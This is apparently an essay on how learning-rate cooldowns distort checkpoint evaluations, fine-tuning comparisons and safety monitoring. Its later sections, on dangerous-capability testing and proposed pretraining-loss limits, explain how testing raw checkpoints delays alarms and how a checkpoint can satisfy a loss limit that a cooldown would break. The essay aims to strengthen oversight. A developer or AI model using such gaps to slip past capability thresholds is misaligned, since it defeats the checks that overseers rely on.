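Benchmark scores also go up and down from one checkpoint to the next. Heineman, Hofmann and colleagues (2025) found in *Signal and Noise* that the ARC-Challenge scores of one-billion-parameter models varied by up to 1.7 points across the final 30 checkpoints, or about 20 answers on a test of little more than a thousand questions. If the 30 scores are independent and normally distributed, their standard deviation is about 0.4 points.

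Heineman and colleagues define a benchmark's noise as the standard deviation of the last few checkpoint scores divided by their mean. To check this measure, they trained ten models that differed only in their initial weights and ten that differed only in data order. Across benchmarks, the noise in the last checkpoints correlated strongly with the noise from initial weights (R² of 0.82), from data order (0.86), and over a whole run (0.95). The last checkpoints of one run are therefore enough to tell which benchmarks are noisy, but they may understate the noise earlier in training because the learning rate is usually low by the end.

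Scatter pushes a score up as often as down, whereas the annealing gap usually pushes it down. If a researcher dates a skill by the first checkpoint above some threshold, scatter makes the date too early, because a single checkpoint can cross the threshold by chance. If the scatter has a standard deviation of 0.4 points and the true score rises by 0.05 points per checkpoint, the first crossing typically comes about eight checkpoints early. The annealing gap makes the date too late, so the two errors may partly cancel.

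Averaging the scores of neighboring checkpoints reduces the scatter but not the gap between the scores and the model's ability. If the scores are independent, the mean of ten has a standard deviation of only 0.13 points, but if each raw checkpoint understates the model's ability by 2 points, so does the mean. Averaging the checkpoints' weights and testing the resulting model reduces both errors. Averaging scores is still useful for comparing raw checkpoints with each other. Heineman and colleagues found that, at almost any point in training, a running average of scores better predicted which of two unfinished models would end up ahead.

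They also recommend replacing right-or-wrong scores with bits per byte, a loss measured on the text of the correct answer. To measure the benefit, they divided the spread of scores between different models by the noise. For one-billion-parameter models, switching to bits per byte raised this ratio from 1.2 to 7.0 on GSM8K and from 1.9 to 88.6 on a set of harder math problems. Bits per byte can show gradual progress long before a small model solves any problems, which makes it easier to date a change precisely. But because it is a loss, the annealing gap probably affects it more than it affects accuracy, so dates taken from raw checkpoints may still be wrong.

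### Repeating a finding on cooled checkpoints

A direct test would measure when the same skills appear in a single run, using both raw checkpoints and branches annealed from them. None of the developmental studies above reports such a test, and few if any seem to exist elsewhere. *Scaling Behavior of Discrete Diffusion Language Models* comes close for loss, finding that the percentage gap between raw and annealed loss stays steady throughout a run. It is still largely unknown whether skills and features shift as evenly.

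Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026) ran the closest test for internal features in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*. They built models whose predictions pass through thousands of labeled concepts and others that the models learn on their own. They measured four aspects of interpretability on the same checkpoints before and after annealing.

Three of the four measures barely changed with annealing. One of them, another language model's rating of how well the tokens linked to a concept matched its label, rose by about 0.45 points on a five-point scale for every tenfold increase in training computation, both before and after annealing. The fourth measure, the overlap between labeled and discovered concepts, fell to between a third and a tenth of its earlier value. The overlap showed almost no clear trend with computation in the unannealed checkpoints (R² of 0.14), but a strong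 one after annealing (about 0.8).

The learning rate may not have caused the large drop in overlap, however. During annealing, Madsen and colleagues also stopped giving the model the correct concepts and limited how many concepts could be active at once, and they attribute the drop to changes of this kind. Their study also compares models across sizes and amounts of computation and does not date events within a run. Still, it suggests that some measures are much more sensitive than others to the state of the checkpoint, so a result for one measure may not hold for others.

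*Train Once, Answer All* (2025) trained a new version of OLMo 2 1B on 210 billion tokens, with several experiments built into the data. The run followed the original learning rate schedule for 90,000 steps and then lowered the rate to zero by step 100,000. Comparing the new model with an original checkpoint that had no such cooldown would have favored the new model, so the researchers took the original model's public checkpoint at step 90,000 and cooled it in the same way. This made the comparison fair, though only at one point in training. The rate was still almost constant this early in the long cosine schedule, so both models had a nearly complete cooldown from the peak.

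Qi and colleagues warned in 2025 about studies based on intermediate checkpoints. *LLM-jp-4 Technical Report* (2026), on a family of Japanese language models, warns that the learning rate has partly decayed at checkpoints taken midway through a cosine schedule, and gives this as a reason for using a WSD schedule with cooled branches instead.

The Gemstones models of McLeish and colleagues would allow a fuller test without new training. A researcher could test the raw and cooled checkpoints of the same run to see whether the skills appear in the same order in both, and how much earlier or later each one appears in the cooled checkpoints. But skills that emerge in the first few billion tokens would need new cooled branches, because the earliest existing one is at 11 billion tokens.

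## What fine-tuning experiments say about uncooled checkpoints

Testing a cooled branch measures the quality of the base model, which most people never use. Developers first post-train it, usually starting with supervised fine-tuning, which is further training on example requests paired with good answers. In several experiments, the better base model did not become the better fine-tuned model, so a cooled branch may not be the right thing to test.

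### Pretraining without a cooldown

Yano and colleagues call their constant-rate schedule Warmup-Stable-Only. Its losses were 0.05 to 0.11 higher than those of the matching runs with a cooldown. The researchers fine-tuned every model on a version of Tülu 3, a public collection of instructions and answers, trying learning rates from 5 × 10⁻⁷ to 1 × 10⁻³ on each and keeping the result with the best AlpacaEval score. In AlpacaEval, a language model compares each answer with one from a reference model, and the score is the share of answers it rates better than the reference.

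| Model and training | Before fine-tuning, constant rate | Before fine-tuning, cooled | After fine-tuning, constant rate | After fine-tuning, cooled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1B, 350 billion tokens | 58.0 | 58.5 | 54.4 | 53.1 |
| 8B, 500 billion tokens | 66.3 | 67.1 | 55.0 | 53.6 |
| 1B, 2 trillion tokens | 60.7 | 62.2 | 50.4 | 49.4 |
| 1B, with mid-training | 42.1 | 42.2 | 36.2 | 35.4 |
| 8B, with mid-training | 62.4 | 64.5 | 44.7 | 42.2 |
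| 1B, 2 trillion tokens, with mid-training | 43.7 | 42.4 | 34.2 | 32.3 |

The scores before and after fine-tuning are averages over different tests, so models can be compared only at the same stage. Before fine-tuning, the cooled model scored higher in five of the six pairs, and the cooled scores in the sixth look like a copying error. After fine-tuning, the constant-rate model scored higher in all six pairs, by 0.8 to 2.5 points.

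Results on the individual tests are less uniform. The constant-rate model's largest lead, in the 8B pair with mid-training, comes entirely from GSM8K, where it scored 54.7 and the cooled model scored 34.5. On the other six tests, the cooled model was ahead by half a point on average. The two had almost the same GSM8K score before fine-tuning (52.8 and 53.9), but they were given eight worked examples then and only one afterward, so the cooled model may have had trouble with the format rather than the math. In the first two pairs, the cooled models lost on AlpacaEval and TruthfulQA but kept a lead of about a point on MMLU after fine-tuning.

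### Why a cooled model may lose more in fine-tuning

Yano and colleagues attribute the reversal to sharpness, which they measure by adding up the curvature of the loss over all the weights. In their 1B models, sharpness was two to three times higher after a decaying schedule than after a constant one.

Sharpness matters because fine-tuning moves the weights away from the point that pretraining reached. *Sharpness-Aware Pretraining Mitigates Catastrophic Forgetting* approximates the resulting rise in pretraining loss as

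forgetting ≈ ½ × (distance moved)² × (curvature in that direction)

Suppose a cooled model starts with a loss 0.07 below the raw model's but has 2.5 times the curvature. If fine-tuning moves both equally far and raises the raw model's loss by F, it raises the cooled model's loss by 2.5F. The cooled model's loss becomes the higher of the two once 1.5F exceeds 0.07, or F exceeds about 0.047. The cooled model would therefore stay ahead only if the fine-tuning was light.

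Yano and colleagues' experiments provide weak direct evidence for this explanation. Across their 1B models, sharpness and the score after fine-tuning had a correlation of −0.71, but with only seven models, chance would produce a correlation that strong about 7% of the time.

Fine-tuning may also act partly as a cooldown. Yano and colleagues lowered the learning rate to zero during fine-tuning, and for the constant-rate models in the first two rows of the table, the best starting rate was 3 × 10⁻⁴, the same rate at which pretraining had ended. Fine-tuning therefore resembled a cooldown on new text and could have removed much of the noise in the weights. That would help the constant-rate models match the cooled ones, but it wouldn't explain why they did better. It also can't explain the 8B result after mid-training, where the best rate was only 1 × 10⁻⁶.

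Rofin, Varre and Flammarion (2026), in *(How) Learning Rates Regulate Catastrophic Overtraining*, tracked sharpness through the training runs of five released model families by adding small random changes to the weights and measuring how much the predictions shifted. In Apertus 8B and SmolLM3 3B, which both used WSD schedules, sharpness stayed flat during the constant phase and rose steeply when the cooldown began. This fits the rule from the theory section that plain gradient descent can't settle where the curvature exceeds 2 divided by the learning rate, a limit that doubles when the learning rate is halved.

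Rofin and colleagues then fine-tuned SmolLM3 checkpoints from different points in pretraining for a fixed number of steps. At high fine-tuning learning rates, checkpoints taken after the cooldown began lost sharply more general ability than those taken before it. The researchers acknowledge that this evidence is correlational, and that a change in the training text when the cooldown began could have contributed. In separate tests on four models with about a billion weights each, lower learning rates preserved more general ability at the same loss on the fine-tuning data. A cooled model's disadvantage therefore depends partly on the learning rate used to fine-tune it.

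### Making the cooldown less harmful

The formula for forgetting suggests that a gentler cooldown would help. *Sharpness-Aware Pretraining Mitigates Catastrophic Forgetting* tests this on a model with 60 million weights trained on 192 billion tokens. A cooldown over 20% of the run gave the lowest pretraining loss, but the shortest one, at 5%, gave the best trade-off between learning to predict code and keeping a low loss on the original text. Choosing the cooldown by pretraining loss would therefore have made it too long for fine-tuning.

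The researchers also tried a different optimizer, sharpness-aware minimization (SAM). It moves the weights a short distance in the direction that raises the loss, computes the gradient there, and applies the resulting update to the original weights. This steers the model towards weights that can change slightly without raising the loss much, but it roughly doubles the computation per step. A workshop version of the paper therefore proposes sharpness-aware decay, which uses SAM only during the cooldown of a WSD run. This gave a better trade-off than an ordinary WSD cooldown with little extra computation.

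At a larger scale, they took an OLMo 2 1B model that had trained on 4 trillion tokens and mid-trained it on 50 billion tokens, once with SAM and once with the usual optimizer. The SAM version lost 31% less of its benchmark performance after fine-tuning on math problems, and 40% less when the researchers rounded its weights to 4 bits. Two branches cooled from the same checkpoint can therefore differ in how much benchmark performance they keep after fine-tuning, and their pretraining losses won't necessarily reflect the difference.

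### Marin's opposite result

The first cooled version of the Marin team's 8B model did well on MMLU but followed instructions badly after fine-tuning with a recipe that had worked for OLMo and Llama 3. The team solved much of the problem by using a much higher learning rate for fine-tuning, and also fixed some bugs in the chat format.

To find the cause, Marin's *Experiment 950* compared three models with 1.4 billion weights, each trained on a trillion tokens of the same text. The team fine-tuned all three with the same recipe and repeated the AlpacaEval comparison four times.

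| Pretraining schedule | Peak learning rate | Mean AlpacaEval score |
|---|---|---|
| WSD | 1 × 10⁻³ | 0.57 |
| Cosine | 1 × 10⁻³ | 0.88 |
| Cosine | 3 × 10⁻⁴ | 1.10 |

The three models had very similar pretraining losses, but the WSD model scored lowest after fine-tuning. It scored below the low-rate cosine model by much more than the scores varied between repeats, but its gap to the high-rate cosine model is less certain. All the scores are close to zero, so the judge hardly ever preferred any of the models to the reference.

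Marin attributes the result to the size of the weights. The WSD schedule keeps the learning rate high the longest, and its model ended with the largest weights. Many layers of a language model give the same output if all their weights grow by the same factor, so the growth didn't affect the pretraining loss. But during fine-tuning, an update of a given size changes large weights by a smaller proportion. The fixed fine-tuning recipe was too weak for the WSD model, whose loss on the fine-tuning data also stayed slightly higher throughout.

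*Weight Decay Improves Language Model Plasticity* (2026) reports a compatible result from pretraining nine models of about a billion weights each, using three learning rates and three strengths of weight decay, and fine-tuning each model on six sets of worked reasoning problems. At every learning rate, stronger weight decay, which tends to keep weights small, led to better results after fine-tuning. The model that did best after pretraining was not always the best after fine-tuning.

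### Whether the experiments conflict

| Experiment | Comparison | Fine-tuning rate | Better after fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yano and colleagues | Constant rate against decaying schedules | Tuned for each model | Constant rate |
| Marin | WSD against cosine | Same for all models | Cosine |
| *Sharpness-Aware Pretraining Mitigates Catastrophic Forgetting* | WSD against cosine | Many rates for each model | WSD |

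Marin compared two kinds of decay and had no model trained without decay, so its result doesn't contradict that of Yano and colleagues. The write-up calls the first schedule "linear" in one place and WSD in another, so its exact shape is uncertain. Yano and colleagues also compared WSD with cosine. After ordinary pretraining, the fine-tuned models were within a point of each other. With mid-training, the WSD models were ahead by 2.4 to 3.5 points in the shorter runs, but the two schedules were about level in the 2-trillion-token run.

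Marin's results differ from the workshop paper's, probably because of the fixed recipe. In the runs without mid-training, Yano and colleagues found that the best fine-tuning learning rate for a constant-rate model was usually about three times the best rate for a cooled one. If they had used a single rate suited to the cooled models, the constant-rate models might well have done worse there too.

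Sharpness and the size of the weights also overlap as explanations. In a layer whose output doesn't depend on the scale of its weights, making the weights 1.4 times as large halves the curvature. Models trained at a high learning rate may therefore be flatter partly because their weights are larger. At a fixed fine-tuning rate, such a model would both learn less and forget less. But weight size can't fully explain the results, because it wouldn't produce the sudden rise in sharpness at the start of a cooldown. It also wouldn't improve the trade-off between learning and forgetting when researchers try every reasonable fine-tuning rate, as they did in the workshop paper.

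### Models that become harder to fine-tune

Springer, Goyal and colleagues (2025), in *Overtrained Language Models Are Harder to Fine-Tune*, reported that too much pretraining can make the fine-tuned model worse. They fine-tuned checkpoints of OLMo-1B on Anthropic-HH, a conversation dataset, using the best learning rate for each checkpoint. The base model kept improving up to 3 trillion tokens. But after fine-tuning, the 3-trillion-token checkpoint did up to 3% worse on AlpacaEval than the 2.3-trillion-token checkpoint, and about 2% worse on the science questions in ARC. Its performance was back at the level of a checkpoint from 1.5 trillion tokens. They call this catastrophic overtraining, and did not see it in OLMo-7B, which they also tested up to 3 trillion tokens.

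These checkpoints come from one run with a falling learning rate, so the later ones had trained on more text and were more fully annealed. Qi and colleagues list the study among those whose comparisons suffer from incomplete decay. The falling rate could affect both parts of the result, because it would improve the later base models and, if cooling makes a model more fragile, would also make them worse after fine-tuning. Rofin and colleagues argue that the decay drives overtraining, rather than the number of tokens alone.

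Springer and colleagues ran a second set of experiments to remove this problem. They trained models with 15 to 90 million weights on 4 to 128 billion tokens, and lowered each model's learning rate to zero on its own cosine schedule. More pretraining still made the models more fragile. When they added random noise of a fixed size to the weights of the 30-million-weight models, the damage grew steadily with the number of pretraining tokens. When they fine-tuned these models on four of the datasets, the loss on the original text eventually rose with more pretraining, even though they had chosen the best fine-tuning learning rate each time.

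An incomplete decay therefore can't explain the whole effect. But these runs don't fully separate the effect of the number of tokens from that of the learning rate, because a cosine schedule 32 times as long also spends 32 times as many steps at low rates. Fine-tuning raw checkpoints from one long constant-rate run would separate the two effects better. In SmolLM3, the only model on which Rofin and colleagues could run something close to this test, forgetting rose mainly after the constant phase.

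The fully decayed models of Qi and colleagues show a milder version of the problem. They pretrained one-billion-weight models on 20 to 320 billion tokens, trained each model on another 50 billion tokens of mostly math, and then fine-tuned it. When they took the most common of 16 answers, accuracy on math problems rose from 8% with 20 billion pretraining tokens to 15% with 80 billion, but only to 17% with 320 billion. On reasoning tests outside math, some scores fell after 160 billion. Their longest run had about 320 tokens per weight, against roughly 3,000 for OLMo-1B, so it is weak evidence about very heavily trained models.

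### Fine-tuning checkpoints throughout a run

*No Second Run* (2026), a report by the Chinese groups SII and Xinxu AI, describes using fine-tuning to monitor a large pretraining run. The model, 801-30B-A3B, is a mixture of experts that uses about 3 billion of its 30 billion weights for each token. The learning rate stayed at 5 × 10⁻⁴ until the last 200 billion of the 11.8 trillion training tokens, so all the checkpoints the team tracked were unannealed.

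The team fine-tuned copies of 23 checkpoints on the same 6.3 billion tokens, a procedure it calls Tiny-SFT. Math, science and code each made up about a third of the tokens, and the small remainder was instruction-following data. The team then compared the checkpoints' average scores on 22 benchmarks before fine-tuning with their average scores on 13 benchmarks afterward.

| Tokens (trillions) | Before fine-tuning | After fine-tuning | Passes over the fine-tuning data |
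|---|---|---|---|
| 4.1 | 60.96 | 65.34 | 2 |
| 5.3 | 61.41 | 66.22 | 2 |
| 7.0 | 60.76 | 66.83 | 2 |
| 8.1 | 64.59 | 70.54 | 1 |
| 9.1 | 65.26 | 71.86 | 1 |
| 11.5 | 65.21 | 72.93 | 1 |

Between 4.1 and 7 trillion tokens, the base score fell by 0.2 points while the fine-tuned score rose by 1.5. Between 8.1 and 11.5 trillion, the base score rose by 0.6 points and the fine-tuned score by 2.4. Someone who saw only the base scores might have stopped the run or changed its recipe. The team had noticed the flattening before 7 trillion tokens and suspected it was linked to a growing imbalance between the model's experts.

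The two kinds of score also ranked the checkpoints differently. The rank correlation between them was 0.80 for the 13 earlier checkpoints and 0.44 for the 10 later ones, where 1 would mean the same order. The team fine-tuned each checkpoint with only one random seed, so some of the differences in order between neighboring checkpoints are probably noise. But most of the noise seems to have been in the base scores, because in the published data the fine-tuned score has a rank correlation of 0.96 with the amount of pretraining in both groups, while the base score has one of 0.84 in the earlier group and 0.42 in the later one.

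The annealing gap probably didn't cause the plateaus, because a steady gap doesn't flatten the curve. The choice of tests is a more likely cause, since the fine-tuned models were scored on different tests, which may have left more room for improvement. Base models also lose points when they don't answer in the expected format, which fine-tuning teaches them to use. The team didn't cool any branches from these checkpoints, so nobody knows whether a cooldown would have revealed the same progress.

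To account for test format directly, the team also scored base checkpoints under several test protocols and kept the best result for each benchmark. The protocols included comparing the probabilities of possible answers and asking for an answer with or without a few examples first. On HumanEval, the ranking of the protocols changed during training. A curve from a single protocol can therefore understate the model's ability by different amounts at different checkpoints, and can jump when the model has only learned the format.

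However, taking the best of several scores biases the result upward. If three protocols measured the same ability with independent errors that had a standard deviation of one point, the best score would be about 0.85 points too high on average. The bias shrinks when one protocol is clearly better than the others, so it can change during a run. To avoid the bias, one could use half of the questions to choose the protocol for each checkpoint and the other half to score the checkpoint.

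Even the fine-tuned score depends on how much fine-tuning the model gets. *No Second Run* describes scores as rising roughly in a straight line with the logarithm of the fine-tuning data:

score = b + k × log₁₀(N/N₀)

In this formula, b is the score after fine-tuning on the smallest amount of data, N₀, and k is the gain from using ten times as much. With invented values, a model with b = 50 and k = 5 scores higher than one with b = 46 and k = 10 until N is about 6.3 times N₀, and lower after that. The team used the formula only to compare different models, but the ranking of two checkpoints from one run could reverse in the same way.

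### Choosing what to measure

A developer who wants to judge the base model or compare pretraining losses needs cooled branches or a good estimate of their scores. Fine-tuned copies can't replace them, because fine-tuning itself changes the loss on ordinary text. But for a model that will go through post-training, the fine-tuned score is more relevant, and it can rank checkpoints differently from the raw or cooled score. None of these studies measured all three scores on the same series of checkpoints, so it is still unknown how often the rankings differ.

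The fine-tuning data, the number of passes and the tests should be the same for every checkpoint in a series. *No Second Run* used two passes for early checkpoints and one for later ones, so its two groups of scores don't form a single curve. The learning rate is an exception, because a fixed rate can favor one kind of checkpoint, as it probably did in Marin's experiment. It is safer to try several rates at each checkpoint and use the best, chosen on questions separate from the test questions.

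One pass of Tiny-SFT takes 6.3 billion tokens, while cooled branches often take 50 to 100 billion. Trying eight learning rates would use about 51 billion tokens, as much as a short cooled branch. To save compute, a developer could try all eight on one early and one late checkpoint, then try only the two or three best rates on the rest.

The developer can take most readings from uncooled checkpoints, since these did better than cooled ones after fine-tuning in all six pairs that Yano and colleagues compared. But those models had at most eight billion parameters, and the advantage varied across tests. The developer should therefore also fine-tune a cooled copy at a few points in the run, choosing its learning rate separately, and check whether it does better than the uncooled one.

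## Capability monitoring, early warning and limits based on loss

Safety evaluators test a model partway through training for dangerous abilities, such as helping someone make a biological weapon, and a low score usually means that training continues. Testing an unannealed checkpoint can make continuing look safer than it is. Limits on pretraining loss, which OpenAI proposed in November 2026, have the same weakness.

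### When developers test a model during training

Developers of the most capable models can sign a European code of practice to help show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) sets out two levels of testing. Signatories run light tests, such as automated benchmarks, throughout a model's life, including its development. They choose the trigger points for these tests, and must describe and justify them in a safety framework. A trigger point can depend on time, training compute, the stage of development or who has access to the model. Signatories must also carry out a full risk assessment before the model goes on the market, and sooner if the light tests give reason for one.

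The measures on trigger points don't mention the learning rate. A developer could follow them while testing only raw checkpoints until late in the run, and would have no reason to look further if the scores were low.

Anthropic's first Responsible Scaling Policy, from September 2023, required the company to test its models after every fourfold increase in effective compute, even in the middle of a training run, and every three months to catch improvements from fine-tuning and new tools. Effective compute is the amount of computation, adjusted for improvements in training methods. According to the commentary *Anthropic rewrote its RSP*, an October 2024 revision required a comprehensive assessment once six months had passed or effective compute had grown more than fourfold since the last one.

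The first policy also had a safety margin, a sixfold "scaling buffer" meant to make the tests give warning early enough. Anthropic (2026) acknowledges in its record of the policy's history that the tests in one domain were not designed to establish this buffer. Anthropic could not confidently predict the buffer with its methods, so it relied on observation and rough predictions. It judged the risk minimal at the time, because capabilities were improving fairly smoothly with scale, but thought it might need numerical predictions later. But scores don't always improve smoothly during a cooldown. OLMo 2 1B, for example, gained 17 points on MMLU during its short mid-training stage.

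Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in the version that took effect in July, instead bases the timing of risk reporting on the calendar and on how models are used. The company publishes a Risk Report every three to six months. If it determines between reports that a model in internal use poses significantly greater risks of certain kinds than earlier models, it has 30 days to publish an analysis. The rules for these reports contain no test at a fixed point in pretraining, no numerical margin and no reference to the learning rate.

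Anthropic would consider one of the policy's thresholds crossed if it observed or expected progress in capabilities at twice the earlier rate, and the automation of research was plausibly a substantial cause. Comparing an unannealed checkpoint of one model with the annealed version of the next would count the gain from annealing as progress, so the models compared should be either all annealed or all unannealed.

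Triggers based on compute also miss the cooldown. Suppose a developer tests a 10-trillion-token run at 0.5 trillion tokens and again after every fourfold increase, at 2 and 8 trillion. If the cooldown starts at 9 trillion, all three tests use raw checkpoints. Compute grows by only 11% during the cooldown, so no test is due while scores may be rising fastest. A trigger based on the stage of development, which the European code allows, would work better. The developer could test a cooled branch shortly before the main cooldown begins and the final model when the cooldown ends.

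### A late alarm

Suppose a developer tests for a dangerous skill every trillion tokens and will pause the run if the score reaches 20%. In this invented example, annealing raises the score by 8 points at every checkpoint.

| Tokens (trillions) | Raw score | Cooled score | Pause on raw score? | Pause on cooled score? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 14% | 22% | No | Yes |
| 6 | 16% | 24% | No | Yes |
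| 7 | 18% | 26% | No | Yes |

The raw scores suggest that the model is approaching the threshold but still below it. In fact all three checkpoints would have been over it after a cooldown. If the scores follow the same straight line outside the table, the cooled score reached 20% at 4 trillion tokens and the raw score will reach it at 8 trillion. The alarm is therefore 4 trillion tokens late:

delay = gap in score ÷ gain in score per trillion tokens = 8 ÷ 2 = 4

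The delay is longer when the model improves more slowly. If it gained only one point per trillion tokens, the same gap would delay the alarm by 8 trillion tokens.

A gap of 8 points is larger than the four or five points that cooling alone added in the clearest cases. Developers' runs have often shown jumps of that size, but usually when they introduced new training text during cooling. It makes sense for an early warning to include the effect of that text, because the finished model will have trained on it. A developer who has already chosen the final mixture should therefore cool a safety branch on it, even though the result won't isolate the effect of the learning rate.

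The simplest correction is to lower the threshold for raw scores. Subtracting the gap from 20% gives 12%, but the model can gain another 2 points between tests, so the threshold has to be 10% for the alarm to come before the cooled score passes 20%. The margin also has to allow for chance, because a score of 20% on a test with 200 questions has a standard error of about 2.8 points.

A lower threshold works only if the developer knows the gap between the raw and cooled scores. If the gap is 12 points, the cooled score will already be 22% when the raw score reaches 10%. If there is no gap, the alarm will come 5 trillion tokens early, and a developer who had to pause at each alarm would soon want to raise the threshold again.

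It would be better to set a low threshold for the raw score, start a cooled branch when a checkpoint reaches it, and base the decision on the branch's score. A false alarm then wastes one cooldown of perhaps 100 billion tokens, or 1% of a 10-trillion-token run. The cooled score arrives only 100 billion tokens later, and the model in the example gains 0.2 points in that time. For skills that depend on following instructions, a fine-tuned copy may be a better test than a cooled one, and the same low threshold could trigger both.

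Weak testing methods can add to the error. In its 2024 review, Anthropic found that some of its tests had lacked basic techniques, such as taking the best of several attempts or prompting the model to reason step by step. The errors from weak testing and from using unannealed checkpoints may not simply add up. In *EvoLM*, the checkpoints' deficit on math problems was much larger with 16 attempts than with one, so a correction based on a single attempt may be too small.

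### OpenAI's loss record

Pachocki argues for tracking loss partly because people can test only for dangerous skills they have thought of. He thinks most of what people call AI methods are ways of using the intelligence that comes from training a model to predict, or equivalently to compress, a very large amount of text. In his view, surprising new abilities mainly come from better compression, so tracking loss, which measures compression, could give warning of abilities that nobody is testing for.

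*OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (overfeed.news, 2026) reports that the loss on the sample of OpenAI's code was about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 and 0.91 for GPT-4, and that a model at about 0.76 began to produce groundbreaking results in mathematics. *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but* (Davidmanheim, 2026) quotes the central paragraph of the proposal. Pachocki expects further transformative abilities at a loss of 0.68 to 0.70 but does not know which ones. The proposal would set a series of limits, and his example of a milestone that would allow developers to pass the first is a successor to today's programs that monitor a model's written reasoning.

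Cotra and Denain calculated the slopes of 0.022 and 0.156 a year two days later by fitting two connected straight lines to the losses of 13 OpenAI models, leaving out OpenAI's unreleased internal model. The lines meet in February 2026, and the second is 7.1 times as steep as the first. The exact ratio is uncertain because so few of the models come after the break. 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), a Chinese account of the debate, gives METR's range for the ratio as roughly 4 to 10 times. It adds that a broad index of capabilities did not speed up by as much.

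GPT-6.2 Astra, released in November, had a loss of 0.761, and the internal model had a loss of 0.732. If the recent slope continued, releases would reach 0.70 in about five months and 0.68 in about six. Starting from the internal model, reaching 0.70 would take two and a half months.

The steep slope may not reflect better pretraining alone. Mowshowitz mentions a concern that the figures may not correct for a change of tokenizer between GPT-4 and GPT-4o. The later tokenizer has a larger vocabulary, which usually means that the same text is split into fewer tokens, each harder to predict. If it produced 5% fewer tokens on OpenAI's code, GPT-4's loss of 0.91 would correspond to 0.958 per token under the new tokenizer, and the drop to GPT-4o's 0.904 would be 0.054 instead of 0.006. Progress before 2026 would then have been faster than the chart suggests, and the acceleration smaller. But the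 tokenizer changed well before 2026, so the change can't have caused the recent fall.

Newer models may also have trained on a larger share of code, which would lower their loss on code more than their gain in general ability would explain. In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, Ivanov tested whether the type of text matters by measuring the losses of open-weight models on web text, code and a miscellaneous collection. The three losses correlated strongly. This weakens the objection, though OpenAI's training mixture may have changed more than those of the open models.

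The sample of code is also small, as OpenAI acknowledges. Toby Ord, a philosopher at Oxford, worries that the curve's shape is an artifact of the measurement, but Mowshowitz doubts this. I expect a small sample to make the curve noisier, but it would not by itself produce a long run of improvements at the end.

### Anthropic's record and reply

On December 4, Kaplan responded by publishing Anthropic's own loss curve. The table shows some points from the curve, as 机器之心 reports them, with scores on Anthropic's internal version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one scale.

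| Model | Date | Loss | Capability index |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 1 | March 2023 | 0.313 | |
| Claude 3 Opus | February 2024 | 0.295 | |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | June 2024 | 0.279 | 130 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 0.279 | 140.5 |
| Claude Mythos Preview | April 2026 | 0.250 | |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | September 2026 | 0.243 | 177.4 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Latest release | 0.237 | 179.4 |
| Internal model | August 2026 | 0.238 | 175.8 |
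| Internal model | November 2026 | 0.225 | 186.3 |

Each company uses its own data and units, so only the shapes of the curves are comparable, as Faisal (2026) explains in *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve*. Anthropic's much lower losses therefore don't show that its models are better than OpenAI's. Anthropic's loss fell by about 0.018 a year between Claude 1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and by about 0.043 a year between April and November 2026. The second rate depends on the internal model at the end of the curve. Without the internal models, the drop since April is 0.013 instead of 0.025. Dating older models by their release and the newest by its internal completion makes the end of the curve look steeper, even if the loss isn't falling faster.

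Kaplan considers loss an excellent research tool but a poor basis for a limit on its own, mainly because it doesn't register what a model gains from reinforcement learning. His best example uses OpenAI's models:

| Model | Loss | Capability index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

A loss limit of 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5 and allowed o3, although o3 scored 12 points higher. Their losses differ by 0.026, or 3%, which is within the range of measured annealing gaps, so an unfinished cooldown in one of the models could have caused the difference. But o1 scored 15.5 points higher than GPT-4o at the same loss, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 10.5 points higher than Claude 3.5 Sonnet, also with no change in loss.

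Kaplan also objects, according to 机器之心, that the loss figure depends on how training ends.

### Whether the published points are cooled

Cotra and Denain describe OpenAI's figures as losses of base models. Developers normally finish the cooldown before post-training begins, so the points for released models probably show losses after cooldown. This is less certain for both companies' internal models, because a developer can measure a base model during pretraining. If the point for an internal model came from a raw checkpoint, the finished model would have a lower loss than the chart shows.

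Old models can cause a smaller error if the developer no longer has the final base model and may have to measure a checkpoint saved shortly before the end of training. With 5% of a linear cooldown left, the learning rate is at 5% of its peak and the excess loss should be about 5% of the full gap, which is negligible. A checkpoint from before the cooldown would have the whole gap, which would make the old model look worse and later progress look faster.

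How much an uncooled point would matter depends on how the gap carries over to other text. In experiments by Yano and colleagues, the gap was 0.05 to 0.11 nats, or 1.8% to 5.4% of the raw loss in the main pretraining runs. The next table compares the absolute and relative gaps with OpenAI's trend at a loss of 0.80. The comparison is only of scale, because the models, text and units differ.

| Assumed gap | Size at a loss of 0.80 | Time at 0.022 a year | Time at 0.156 a year |
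|---|---|---|---|
| 1.8% | 0.014 | 8 months | 1 month |
| 5.4% | 0.043 | 2 years | 3 months |
| 0.05 nats | 0.05 | 2.3 years | 4 months |
| 0.11 nats | 0.11 | 5 years | 8 months |

For text as predictable as OpenAI's code, the percentages are probably the better guide. If so, differences in cooling can't explain the acceleration. The loss fell by about 0.15 from GPT-4 to GPT-6.2 Astra, and nearly all of that fall came in 2026. Even if every older point were raw and every recent one cooled, a gap of 5.4% would account for only about a third of it.

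The gap in loss between annealed and unannealed checkpoints can be as large as the improvement from one model to the next. The loss of Anthropic's November internal model is 0.012, or 5%, lower than that of Fable 5.2, which is about as large as the largest percentage gap. In late November, the company announced that it would delay pretraining its next frontier model by at least six weeks. At its recent pace, its loss falls by about 0.005, or 2%, in six weeks, which is close to the smallest gap. Anyone who wants to use loss to slow development by weeks or months has to know whether each reading comes from an annealed model.

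### What a measuring rule would have to fix

Suppose developers agree not to train a model to a loss below 0.70. A raw checkpoint with a loss of 0.715 complies, but a cooldown would lower its loss by 3%, to 0.694, which is below the limit.

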